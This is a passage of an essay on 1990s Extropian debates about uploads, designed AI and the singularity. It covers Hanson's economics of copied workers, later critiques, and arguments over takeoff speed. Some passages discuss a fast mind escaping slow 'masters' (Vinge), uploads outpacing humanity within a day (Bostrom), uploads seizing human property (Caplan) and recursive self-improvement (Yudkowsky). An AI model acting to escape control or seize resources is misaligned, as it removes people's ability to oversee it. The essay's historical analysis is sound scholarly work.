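| Moravec, 1994 | Robots that reason like people | 2030–2040 | Not yet due, but software can already reason |
| Drexler, 1995 | Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | Nobody had built an assembler |
| Clark, 1999 | Uploads soon after nanotechnology | None given | Untested |
| Leitl, 1999 | Bred AI before uploads, using molecular computers | None given | Untested |
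| Yudkowsky, 1999 | War fought with nanotechnology | Before 2015 | None |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Superhuman seed AI | 2020 | Not yet |
| Den Otter, 1999 | Uploads, if assemblers arrived in 2015 | 2020 | The assemblers did not arrive |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Headbands connecting minds to computers | 2020 | Implants in a small number of patients |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Uploads without nanotechnology | 2040 | Not yet due |

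These forecasts went wrong mainly because the nanotechnology they expected has not arrived. Clark, Leitl and den Otter had all made claims about what would follow it, so their argument remains undecided. This affected Yudkowsky's dates less, because in the CRNS system he estimated AI and uploading separately from assemblers. His date for AI was wrong but not absurd. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without special training for each, though it could not redesign itself.

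Engineered AI has since become useful for a wide range of intellectual work. Language models can converse, translate, write and correct computer programs, and work through long problems in mathematics and science. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Later systems are considerably stronger, but they still make mistakes that a competent person would not.

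The Extropians were arguing about the first superhuman minds. AI is superhuman at some tasks but not yet at everything, so whether it has already beaten uploads depends on the standard used. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would arrive in 2030 without their intervention. Some other forecasters expect it sooner, and others much later.

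No human upload exists, and nobody is close to making one. *Research Report* (2025), from the State of Brain Emulation project, sets a minimum standard. A model must include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish between types of cell, and work at the speed neurons fire. For a person, 95% is about 82 billion neurons, about five million times as many as in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged.

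The Allen Institute nevertheless reports that scientists now think human brain emulation will happen eventually. But people who study the subject no longer assume that uploads might come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong memo, examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to reduce the risks of superintelligence while other researchers are developing it.

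### A method that none of them expected

Today's AI fits the definition of designed AI, since engineers build it without copying anyone's brain. But most people in the 1990s took designing a mind to mean writing down how it works, and engineers did not build today's AI that way.

To make a language model, engineers write a program for an artificial neural network, a large set of simple calculations controlled by billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. The program reads a passage of text and predicts what comes next. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts them all. After the program has done this with trillions of words, the network can write fluently and state many facts about the world. Engineers then train it further by rewarding good answers, such as a computer program that passes its tests. They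 choose the network's layout, the text and the rewards, but they never write down the rules of grammar or everyday facts, such as that baths can overflow.

Yudkowsky wrote in his plan that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, and that it was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Engineers have put a great deal of skill into language models, but the principle behind their training is fairly simple, and much of the progress has come from using more hardware and more text.

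Leitl was closer, because breeding and training both need a good test and a lot of computing power, and both produce programs that nobody fully understands. But a breeder makes random changes and sees which ones help, and very few do in a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Training calculates a useful direction in which to adjust all the numbers at once, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network. Engineers could therefore get impressive results from ordinary silicon chips, without the molecular computers that Leitl thought would make breeding easy.

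In 1993 Moravec listed neural networks among the ways that robots of the 2010s might learn, and described how the networks would repeatedly adjust their settings to bring their responses closer to an ideal. He saw this as a way for a robot to improve its skills at work, and did not suggest that a machine could learn to reason and use language the same way.

Artificial neural networks also descend from the attempts to imitate nervous systems that Moravec had found so slow. But they resemble brains only loosely, since their units are far simpler than living neurons and nobody sets their weights by measuring a brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 calls modern AI systems "fundamentally different" from brains despite the similar vocabulary.

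Language models can copy human knowledge, arguments and turns of phrase from the writing of millions of people, without a scan of anyone's brain.

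## What would an economy of copied minds be like?

In the second half of *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson asked what would happen to wages and wealth if employers could copy workers. He assumed that human labour would still be valuable when uploads arrived. Better tools would have made everyone far richer but would produce much less without people to use them, so most people would still work for a living. He did not think this would be true if designed AI came first. Owning loyal machines with human abilities would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and people would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

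To copy an upload, technicians would read out the state of its brain and write it into a second computer. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as they had different experiences. The copy would already know everything the original knew, so nobody would have to raise or train it. An employer who wanted another worker would only need another computer, and perhaps a robot body.

### The contract lawyer

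Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job and her spouse, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson thought she might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to earn enough to find life worth living.

The copy could even pay for her own creation. A lender would advance the price of her computer and body, and she would repay it from her wages. Hanson gave no figures, but an invented example shows how the process would continue:

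1. Contract lawyers earn $70,000 a year. A copy's loan payments come to $8,000, and she would find life worth living on another $2,500.
2. She can therefore earn $59,500 more than she needs, so she and the lender both want to go ahead.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and the one after that. As more lawyers look for work, the wage falls.
4. Another upload lawyer wants at least $5,000 a year after loan payments. She stops making copies when the wage reaches $13,000.
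5. The original lawyer continues until the wage reaches $10,500, which is 15% of what it was at the start.

The wage would fall to the lowest level that any capable upload would accept. Hanson argued that this would happen even if most lawyers refused on principle to copy themselves, as long as there were too many willing uploads for them to agree among themselves to keep wages high. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would be out of work, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of the same woman.

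Uploads could enter other occupations more slowly. If no upload knew a trade, a copy could borrow money to learn it, as long as the wage would repay the loan. Hanson expected programmers to lose their jobs before janitors, because early uploads would have poor bodies or none. He also thought a large family of copies might do badly at creative work, where it helps if people think differently from one another.

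He compared training an upload to writing software, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A family of copies might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover its training costs, and might decide together how many copies to make. This could hold wages up for a while, but high wages would give a rival family a reason to learn the same job.

### Who would gain and who would lose?

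In a footnote, Hanson based his reasoning on a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and capital. He did not specify the powers. With values that economists often use, the model is:

Y = K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

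wage = 0.7 × K^0.3 × L^−0.3

If K stays fixed, the wage falls as L rises, because each worker has fewer machines to work with. The wage is proportional to L^−0.3, so it falls to 15% of its old level when the workforce has grown by a factor of 0.15^(−1/0.3), or about 560. Output then rises by a factor of 560^0.7, or about 84. Owners of capital receive 30% of output in this model, so their income also rises about 84-fold.

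Suppose the average person originally earned $70,000 in wages and $30,000 from capital. The results would be:

| Person | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who owns nothing | $70,000 | $10,500 |
| Worker with 2.4% of an average share of capital | $70,700 | $70,700 |
| Worker with an average share | $100,000 | $2.5 million |
| New copy who owns nothing | None | $10,500 before loan payments |

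Someone who received only about $720 a year from capital would break even. This is why Hanson thought an upload economy could make almost everyone better off, even though it would greatly reduce the value of people's skills. He wrote that people with a good mix of investments could stop working and still keep getting richer. But anyone who depended entirely on wages would lose 85% of their income.

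These figures hold only if the copies can do all the work that people do, since people would earn more in any job that uploads still needed them for. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the powers in the formula. If both were 0.5, a workforce only 44 times as large would lower the wage to 15% of its original level, and capital income would rise less than sevenfold.

The fall in wages depends on holding capital fixed. If capital had also grown 560-fold, wages would not have fallen. But more capital would not protect workers for long if people were free to make copies. New machines and buildings would raise the wage, which would make it worthwhile to create more copies until the wage fell back.

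The example also leaves out the cost of the computers. With the lawyer's figures, loan payments would take about three quarters of the copies' wages, and much of that money would go towards building hardware. If the owners had to pay for the hardware out of their extra income, they would gain less than the table shows.

### Which uploads would multiply?

Hanson expected copying to change what people valued, because those who were willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber everyone else. This kind of selection also happens among ordinary people, but very slowly. Hanson gave the example of the Hutterites, a North American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in a million belonged to such a group, all their children stayed in it, and everybody else only replaced themselves, the group would need nine or ten generations to match the rest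 of the population. In that time, more than two hundred years, the world might change in ways that favoured different people. An upload whose family doubled every month would have a million copies in twenty months.

Copying would also pass on values much more reliably than raising children does, because a new copy starts with exactly the original's opinions, while a child may reject its parents' way of life.

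The first people to multiply would be capable workers who would accept very low wages and, as Hanson put it, "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. The population would soon consist mainly of copies of a few early uploads with the most extreme values.

He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible in the long run. Someone who made copies just for the pleasure of having them would have a large family for a while, but the family would run out of money. People who were too shy about copying would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. The most successful families would be those who earned the highest long-term return on everything they spent, whether on copies, training or leisure. They would still take time off if it made them more productive, but would give up luxuries that did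 not. They would have few children, because copying an adult would be much cheaper.

Uploads would also come to think differently about death. Suppose an upload could make a copy to take on a project that would probably fail, leaving the copy to run out of money and lose her computer. Many people would refuse to make such a copy. Others might think it no worse than getting drunk at a party and forgetting what happened, since the original would survive and only the copy's recent experiences would be lost. Hanson thought people who felt this way would take more profitable risks and gradually become more common.

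Once copying became cheap, the uploads most willing to be copied could come to outnumber the rest. How far values would change after that is less clear, because evolution requires differences and exact copies begin with none. Hanson expected people's values to drift as they aged or adapted to harsh conditions. He also thought that someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them, and claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart. The twin comparison is weak evidence about people who might live for centuries among their own copies.

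He also raised the more disturbing possibility that experimenters could try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, and restart from the same saved copy whenever an attempt failed. He did not advocate this and suspected that people were varied enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought somebody would probably do it if it worked.

### Early uploads, theft and Hanson's remedies

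The earliest uploads might have a large advantage. If scanning a new brain cost much more than copying an existing upload, employers would prefer uploads who already had experience and a good reputation. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job, leaving no room for others who were just as able. He expected this advantage to grow if governments delayed the technology, because copying would be cheaper by the time uploading began.

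Theft would be a danger even to successful uploads, because someone who stole a single copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Hanson expected uploads to be nervous about security. Some might keep their brains in artificial skulls that self-destructed when anyone broke in, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

His main advice for ordinary people was to own more than their ability to work, by investing in mutual funds and property and, if possible, selling a fraction of their future wages in exchange for other assets. This would work only if they acted early, because investors would pay very little for a share of anyone's future earnings once they expected uploads to push wages down. People who were already poor would also have little to invest.

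If voters demanded protection, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the money going to people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He pointed out in a footnote that such a tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich, if each copy counts as one person. In the lawyer example, a copy has $2,500 a year left after paying her lender, while many of the people receiving the tax money might have far more.

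He also wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, because violence is more common between groups who live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they have tall friends and would worry about which group might be attacked next. He therefore warned against confining uploads to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits his own tax proposal, because making up for people's lost wages might require a heavy tax.

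### The argument with James Hughes

In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and replied on the World Transhumanist Association's email list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, later printed their exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

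Hughes read the essay as an argument for letting the market put most people out of work. Owning shares in mutual funds did not reassure him, because he thought his country's politics were controlled by unaccountable elites who did not mind growing inequality. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on how many uploads people could create, and strong regulation to slow the change down. He suggested, as examples, laws that would cap the working week at 50 hours and require uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on their own enrichment.

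Hanson replied that he had been trying to forecast what would happen, not to recommend it. Economists usually analyse a lightly regulated market first, because it is simpler, and then consider what various policies would change. He denied being a libertarian and said he remained open to redistribution, but he wanted to know whom Hughes would take money from and whom he would give it to. There were several ways to decide who was poor:

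- Counting individuals, the poorest would be uploads with many copies and low wages.
- Counting each family of copies as a unit, those same uploads would be the richest, because their families would be the largest.
- Compared with what they needed to stay alive, many humans would be poorer than uploads, who could live on far less.
- Counting people who might exist, the poorest would be the uploads whom a limit on copying would prevent from existing.

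Hughes said that taking from the rich to give to the poor "will do nicely", whatever kind of beings they were. He didn't think possible people had any rights. But he said he did not know whether to treat a family of copies as one rich person or a great many poor ones, and suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Hughes was about the moral importance of people who might be created. Hanson thought it was good to create someone whose life would be worth living, so he saw a serious moral loss in a law that raised wages by preventing billions of such lives. Hughes pointed out that this resembled what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Hanson answered that this conclusion had never seemed repugnant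 to him.

He also doubted that governments could raise wages by much. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the law requires a wage of $100. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers, which would cost him $1 million a year if he obeyed the law. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies would not complain, since they would all be John Smith. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer in the world that could run an upload.

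Hughes agreed that enforcement would have to be global, but thought cheaper surveillance might make it affordable. He said that he broke the speed limit on his way to work every day and had received only two tickets in ten years, but that trackers in cars would catch every speeding driver.

Hanson's example depends on hardware becoming extremely cheap. He estimated in 1994 that an upload would need 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, about as much as a thousand modern graphics processors hold, so John Smith would have to hide about ten million processors. Inspectors could find that much hardware quite easily today, but it would be much harder to find if the same computing power fitted into a cupboard.

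### What changed in *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), and added material for a revised edition in 2018. He now called uploads "ems", short for emulations. His basic argument about wages was the same, but he was more precise about how far they would fall. By the time technicians had scanned 1,000 people who competed for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways of adjusting their minds, he expected almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

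In an interview with Gizmodo, he broke down the wage for each type of job into three parts:

- the cost of renting and running the computer
- the cost of training one upload, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payment it took to get two productive uploads to compete for the job

If training cost $1 million, for instance, it would add $100 to the cost of each worker in a job with 10,000 copies, but $100,000 in a job with only ten. Intelligence and talent would add very little to anyone's pay. Employers today pay lawyers more than janitors partly because few people can do a lawyer's job, but they could copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as anyone else. *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson's conclusion that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Wages would be more equal, though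 wealth might not be.

In 1994 Hanson had emphasised that the winners would be people who would accept a hard life, but in the book he expected most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, whom he compared in ability to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. The copies would work hard for low pay, but in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger, illness or dirt. In the book's *Introduction*, he wrote, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

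Copies that Hanson called spurs would do most of the work. A spur starts fresh, does a task lasting a few hours, and then ends or retires to a much slower and cheaper life. Hanson estimated that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although employers would lose whatever the copies learned on the job. Scott Alexander imagined an extreme version in his review of Hanson's book. An upload spends every day on holiday, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, who work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure, but at any moment 99.9% of the workforce is working.

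Humans would live away from the uploads' cities, most of them comfortably retired on their investments. Hanson expected those investments to grow rapidly with the upload economy, which he thought might double every month. The world economy today takes about fifteen years to double.

In the same model, an economy that doubles both its capital and its workers doubles its output. Factories today can make machines but not workers, so a shortage of workers holds them back. In an upload economy, factories could make both. Hanson therefore looked at how quickly machines could copy themselves. One 3D printer could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also noted that farming economies had grown much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another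 jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

### What did economists object to?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, counted the wage argument among the book's highlights. Malthus had argued in 1798 that population growth would keep wages close to subsistence. Caplan considered this theory a colossal failure for biological humans, but he agreed that it would finally make sense for minds that people could copy like software.

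Caplan thought the growth forecast was the craziest claim in *The Age of Em*. He argued in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning laws, would slow such an economy down. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have a strong incentive to remove the obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. Caplan replied that faster growth would keep creating new obstacles. He put the chance that uploads would lead to the economy doubling every month at no more than one in a million, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth would agree with him.

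Caplan's estimate of one in a million is hard to defend for an economy that nobody has observed, but he was right that Hanson's evidence was weak. A printer that can make its own parts still needs someone to supply it with materials and electricity, and two past jumps in growth are too few to predict a third. The argument about wages requires only that people can create workers faster than they can create the capital to employ them, so it doesn't depend on monthly doubling.

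Caplan also expected employers to copy the most robot-like humans, modest workaholics with little life of their own, and to treat them as slaves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes him as saying that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. Hanson replied that workers had always varied in how much they would put up with. In the United States, France and Germany between 1820 and 1850, men worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still understand them by comparing them with people today.

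On slavery, Hanson argued that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people by torturing them. Caplan pointed out that the research on motivation comes from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed.

Hanson also argued in the book that slavery would bring little profit because free uploads would work for so little, but his own figures weaken this argument. If wages were four times the cost of running an upload, an owner who paid only the running cost could save three quarters of the wage bill. An owner also wouldn't need to find someone willing to accept a hard life, as Hanson's lenders did.

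The two also disagreed about whether humans would be safe. Caplan thought it strange to call humans marginal if they owned most of the world's wealth. But he doubted that they would keep it, because many generations of uploads might pass in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be about 40%. This assumes roughly 100 generations a year. In the book, a typical upload runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so a year would contain only about 40 generations of 25 years each. That would lower the chance to 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered Caplan that he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

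Alexander worried more about changes to the uploads' minds. Employers might remove the wish for leisure with something like a permanent dose of stimulants, or control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. The uploads might then be content to work without a break. Hanson assumed that people would understand the brain too poorly to make more than limited adjustments, but Alexander's examples would require little understanding, since doctors can already produce some of these effects with drugs.

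Other economists doubted the whole scenario. According to Hanson's survey of reviews, *Age of Em Criticism*, Tyler Cowen liked the book but valued it more as an indirect commentary on the present. The Washington Monthly reviewer wrote that Cowen did not believe the future it describes would happen, and agreed with him. Hanson had little success interesting other economists in the subject. He told Hughes that he had tried some formal modelling a few years after the 1994 essay, but colleagues told him that pursuing it would hurt his career.

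### Copying AI workers

Economists can apply much of the same reasoning to designed AI. A company that has trained an AI system can run another copy for the cost of the hardware, and can divide the cost of training among all the copies, as in Hanson's formula for wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses nearly the same model as the worked example above. It adds a number A for the level of technology:

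Y = A × L^a × K^b

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

When a is between 0 and 1, the wage falls as the number of workers rises, whether the new workers are people or machines. Better technology or more capital can raise it again. With the powers used earlier, a 560-fold increase in the workforce would leave wages unchanged only if A rose almost sevenfold, or if capital also rose 560-fold.

Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, because machines do not need food or housing. Hanson's uploads would have the same effect on humans who owned nothing, but his scenario depended on at least a few people being willing to be copied for low pay. An AI company needs no volunteers and can profit by adding copies as long as customers pay more than the hardware costs to run.

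In the model, AI can do everything workers do. Current systems can do parts of many jobs but cannot yet replace people in most of them. Workers who do the remaining parts may become more valuable as the rest gets cheaper. If AI could eventually do whole jobs, people who owned capital would again be much better protected than people who relied on wages. In 1994, Hanson gave the same investment advice to anyone preparing for AI to arrive before uploads.

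## How fast would the first superhuman minds improve?

The Extropians expected superhuman minds to run more quickly on faster hardware and to redesign themselves to think better. Copying a mind adds workers without making any of them cleverer.

Suppose a research project would take one person ten years, and two of those years are steps that must be done in order. A thousand copies of that person could divide the other eight years of work among themselves and finish in just over two years. A single mind running a thousand times faster would finish in under four days. But if the problem were too hard for the original person, more copies or more speed might not help, and someone would have to improve the mind itself.

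| Path | Running faster | Making copies | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Yes | Yes | Hard, because people can make an upload without understanding how it thinks |
| Designed AI | Yes | Yes | Easier, if the AI can understand its own program |
| Evolved AI | Yes | Yes | Hard to do deliberately, though breeding can continue |
| IA | No, because living neurons set the pace | No | Slow, because it means altering a living brain |

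Uploads and designed AI look alike in the first two columns. The Extropians argued mostly about the third column, and about whether speed alone would transform the world.

### An upload 7 millimetres tall

A mind running hundreds of times faster than normal would find an ordinary body frustratingly slow. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested giving fast uploads smaller bodies. He assumed engineers could build an upload's brain from Drexler's mechanical nanocomputers. An upload about 7 millimetres tall could then carry its brain in its own skull, move about 260 times faster than a person, and think fast enough to keep up with its body. The brain would use about 16 watts.

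The factor of 260 is the ratio of the two heights, since a person 1.8 metres tall is 1,800 ÷ 7 ≈ 257 times as tall as the upload. Hanson did not give the derivation, but it follows from the way strength and weight change with size. If a body shrinks by a factor of k in every direction:

- The force of its muscles depends on their cross-section, so it falls by k².
- Its mass falls by k³.
- Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it rises by k.
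- Each movement covers a distance k times shorter. Its duration is √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration), which falls by √(k × k) = k.

An arm 257 times shorter therefore completes a movement in 1/257 of the time.

For such an upload, one ordinary second would feel like more than four minutes. Hanson imagined an artificial sun that would rise and set about 260 times in an ordinary day. Gravity would feel so weak that a cup falling off a table 3 millimetres high would seem to take more than six seconds to reach the floor. Hanson thought these uploads would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. If they were as dense as people, they would weigh only about four thousandths of a gram, so 16 watts would be a lot of heat for their size.

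The rest of the world would not speed up with the uploads. A radio signal takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 17 seconds to them. A laboratory culture that needs a week to grow would seem to take five years. Hanson expected early uploads to work mostly beside people, in workplaces that ran at human speed, so they might not earn enough more to pay for very fast hardware. Extra speed would become more worthwhile once whole communities of uploads adopted it. If they could also increase their wealth faster, he expected interest rates to rise in proportion.

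By Hanson's estimate, an upload running at normal speed would need ten of today's graphics processors, so one of these minds would need about 2,600. At roughly 700 watts each, those processors would use more than 100,000 times as much power as the tiny brain Hanson described.

### Vinge and weak superhumanity

In 1993 Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out after a few years, which would be only a couple of minutes for the masters. But he expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

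Vinge thought strong superhumanity would require more than speeding up a mind. He could not say exactly what it would be like, but he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life as a dog.

Vernor Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. He argued mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Machines would run such simulations faster still, so he expected another jump in the pace of progress.

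Hanson thought that people had discussed Vinge's singularity concept endlessly without examining it closely. He invited 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). After Vinge replied to them, anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Hanson later published 15 of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

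In his post of 16 September, Vinge distinguished between a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable Singularity. He liked uploading because it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", but he thought its most conservative form would produce only weak superhumanity, by running uploads at higher clock speeds. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", though outsiders would still see a kind of superhumanity. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI, and thought intelligence amplification (IA) might develop slowly and then become explosive.

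Vinge also ranked the outcomes, while calling it "really foolish" to bet on them:

1. A very hard takeoff in a system made of many small, widely distributed processes
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity
3. IA, which he considered as likely as the next outcome
4. "Metaman", a very gentle takeoff in which people and their machines gradually become something like a single organism

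He ranked no specific outcome below these, so uploads are not on his list. The two outcomes he thought most likely were almost opposites, and which one happened would depend largely on whether anyone learned to build extremely complex software.

### Does faster thinking produce faster growth?

Hanson accepted that people might create superhuman AI and transform the world within a billion years. He objected to the claim that this would take a few decades, with most of the change coming in the last few years. In a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. If progress means economic growth, he saw two problems:

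- Growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster.
- Computers had become enormously faster over the previous century, but growth had not increased much.

Hal Finney, a programmer and regular member of the list, replied the same day. He answered the first objection by saying that many things affect progress, and powerful computers could still be one of them. His answer to the second was that computers might not yet be powerful enough to matter. He suggested comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower. At the existing rate of growth, computers would provide most of the combined total within a few decades. If they could also solve problems as people do, and later had thousands or millions of times humanity's power, problem-solving might increase in proportion.

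Hanson replied that even if total computing power set the pace of growth, it would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years would still be much faster than the world economy grows today. Finney also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could adopt them. Hanson thought this had been true for a long time, and that how fast people could absorb change had always limited growth.

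Hanson's first objection shows that growth can speed up without faster brains, but leaves open whether faster brains would also speed it up. His second is harder to answer, but the computers of 1998 mostly did calculations for people, who had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. Those people didn't work any faster as the computers sped up.

Hanson gave up the discussion after Vinge's post of 16 September, beginning his reply "O.K. Uncle". He had concluded that Vinge meant little more by "Singularity" than that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his views about how quickly those changes would come.

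### Bostrom's 24 hours

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued that weak superhumanity would be quite enough. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, wanted an argument that did not depend on anyone learning to write superintelligent software:

1. People develop a general assembler in the first half of the 21st century.
2. They use it to make uploads.
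3. They also build Drexler's nanocomputer, which is the size of a sugar cube and has a million times the processing power of a brain.
4. They run the best human minds on these computers. After one day, each mind has lived for a million days, or about 2,700 years.
5. In that time the uploads design better computers. They test their ideas in a molecular laboratory that works at molecular speeds, so they do not have to wait for people to do experiments.
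6. With enough raw materials, they build larger and faster computers for themselves, along with machines to collect more materials.

Bostrom thought all this could happen in less than 24 hours. He argued only that a Singularity would come no later than uploading, and allowed that it might come sooner.

Much depends on the laboratory in step five, since an hour's wait for an ordinary experiment would feel like 114 years to the uploads. Step four is also doubtful, because nobody knows whether a human mind can stay sane and productive for thousands of years. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might go crazy or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years. At Bostrom's speed, they would live through the first few hundred years within hours. People could restart the uploads from earlier copies, but the restarted uploads would not remember anything learned after those copies were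 made.

Bryan Moss, another member of the list, objected that chaos seems to play an important role in the brain, and that computers simulate chaotic systems badly. This would prevent a computer from predicting exactly what a person would think. But an upload only needs to think as well as the person did, and a living brain would not follow exactly the same course twice either.

Hanson did not discuss Bostrom's argument at the time, because he wanted people to focus on Vinge and believed Vinge had rejected it. Five days later, Vinge wrote that he did not think he had rejected it.

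### A few big wins or many small ones?

Yudkowsky expected intelligence to rise fast even without nanotechnology, because a seed AI could work on its own design. Max More had doubted that AI would go straight from human level to far above it. He pointed out that people already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make themselves much smarter.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, modeled an AI's self-improvement in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the hardware available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and frees power for more intelligence. He expected progress to halt at a bottleneck until the AI understood its own architecture. Its intelligence would then rise in a "sharp snap", starting below the human level and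 quickly passing it.

The size of the AI's sudden jump in intelligence would depend partly on how inefficient the first version was. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to reach human level, then once it became as efficient as a brain, it could maintain that level with 1% of its hardware and use the rest to go further. But if programmers managed to get human-level ability from a tenth of the brain's computing power, the AI would have no such reserve. It might then stay at about human level for years, though Yudkowsky thought it would take at most ten years to get past it.

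Yudkowsky later described the process as a series in which the AI uses each gain in intelligence to make the next. Suppose the first gain is 10 points. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total levels off near 20 points, but if each is 10% larger, the total grows without limit. Steady progress would require a delicate balance between these cases, so he expected long halts and sudden jumps.

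Hanson did not believe the gains would continue. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10% better. It would start with the easiest and most promising. As it improved, it could carry out any one idea faster, but the remaining ideas would be harder and more likely to fail. He asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, when this had not happened in computer hardware.

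Yudkowsky welcomed this as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear" and agreed that an AI would use up the easy ideas at any one level of intelligence, but he said it could think of new ones at the next level. He compared it to climbing a ladder on which each rung makes the climber's arms longer. The climber will go all the way to the top unless the next rung is ever out of reach, in which case the climber will hang there until somebody helps.

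The two also disagreed about the history of AI. Yudkowsky saw a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His examples included neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could invent new rules of thumb. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as the experts. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that most of the big wins had already been found, and had turned to collecting huge numbers of small facts.

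Yudkowsky also argued that human history was a poor guide, because evolution had improved people, while a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson thought human culture already improved itself. A society can change what it teaches its children, who are then better educated and can change the teaching again. Breakthroughs in human history had raised the rate of growth without causing an instant jump in the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, had not multiplied by a hundred in a few years.

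### How much harder does each improvement get?

Hanson thought the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth was one that Yudkowsky had published on his website. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. They will need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is:

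2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

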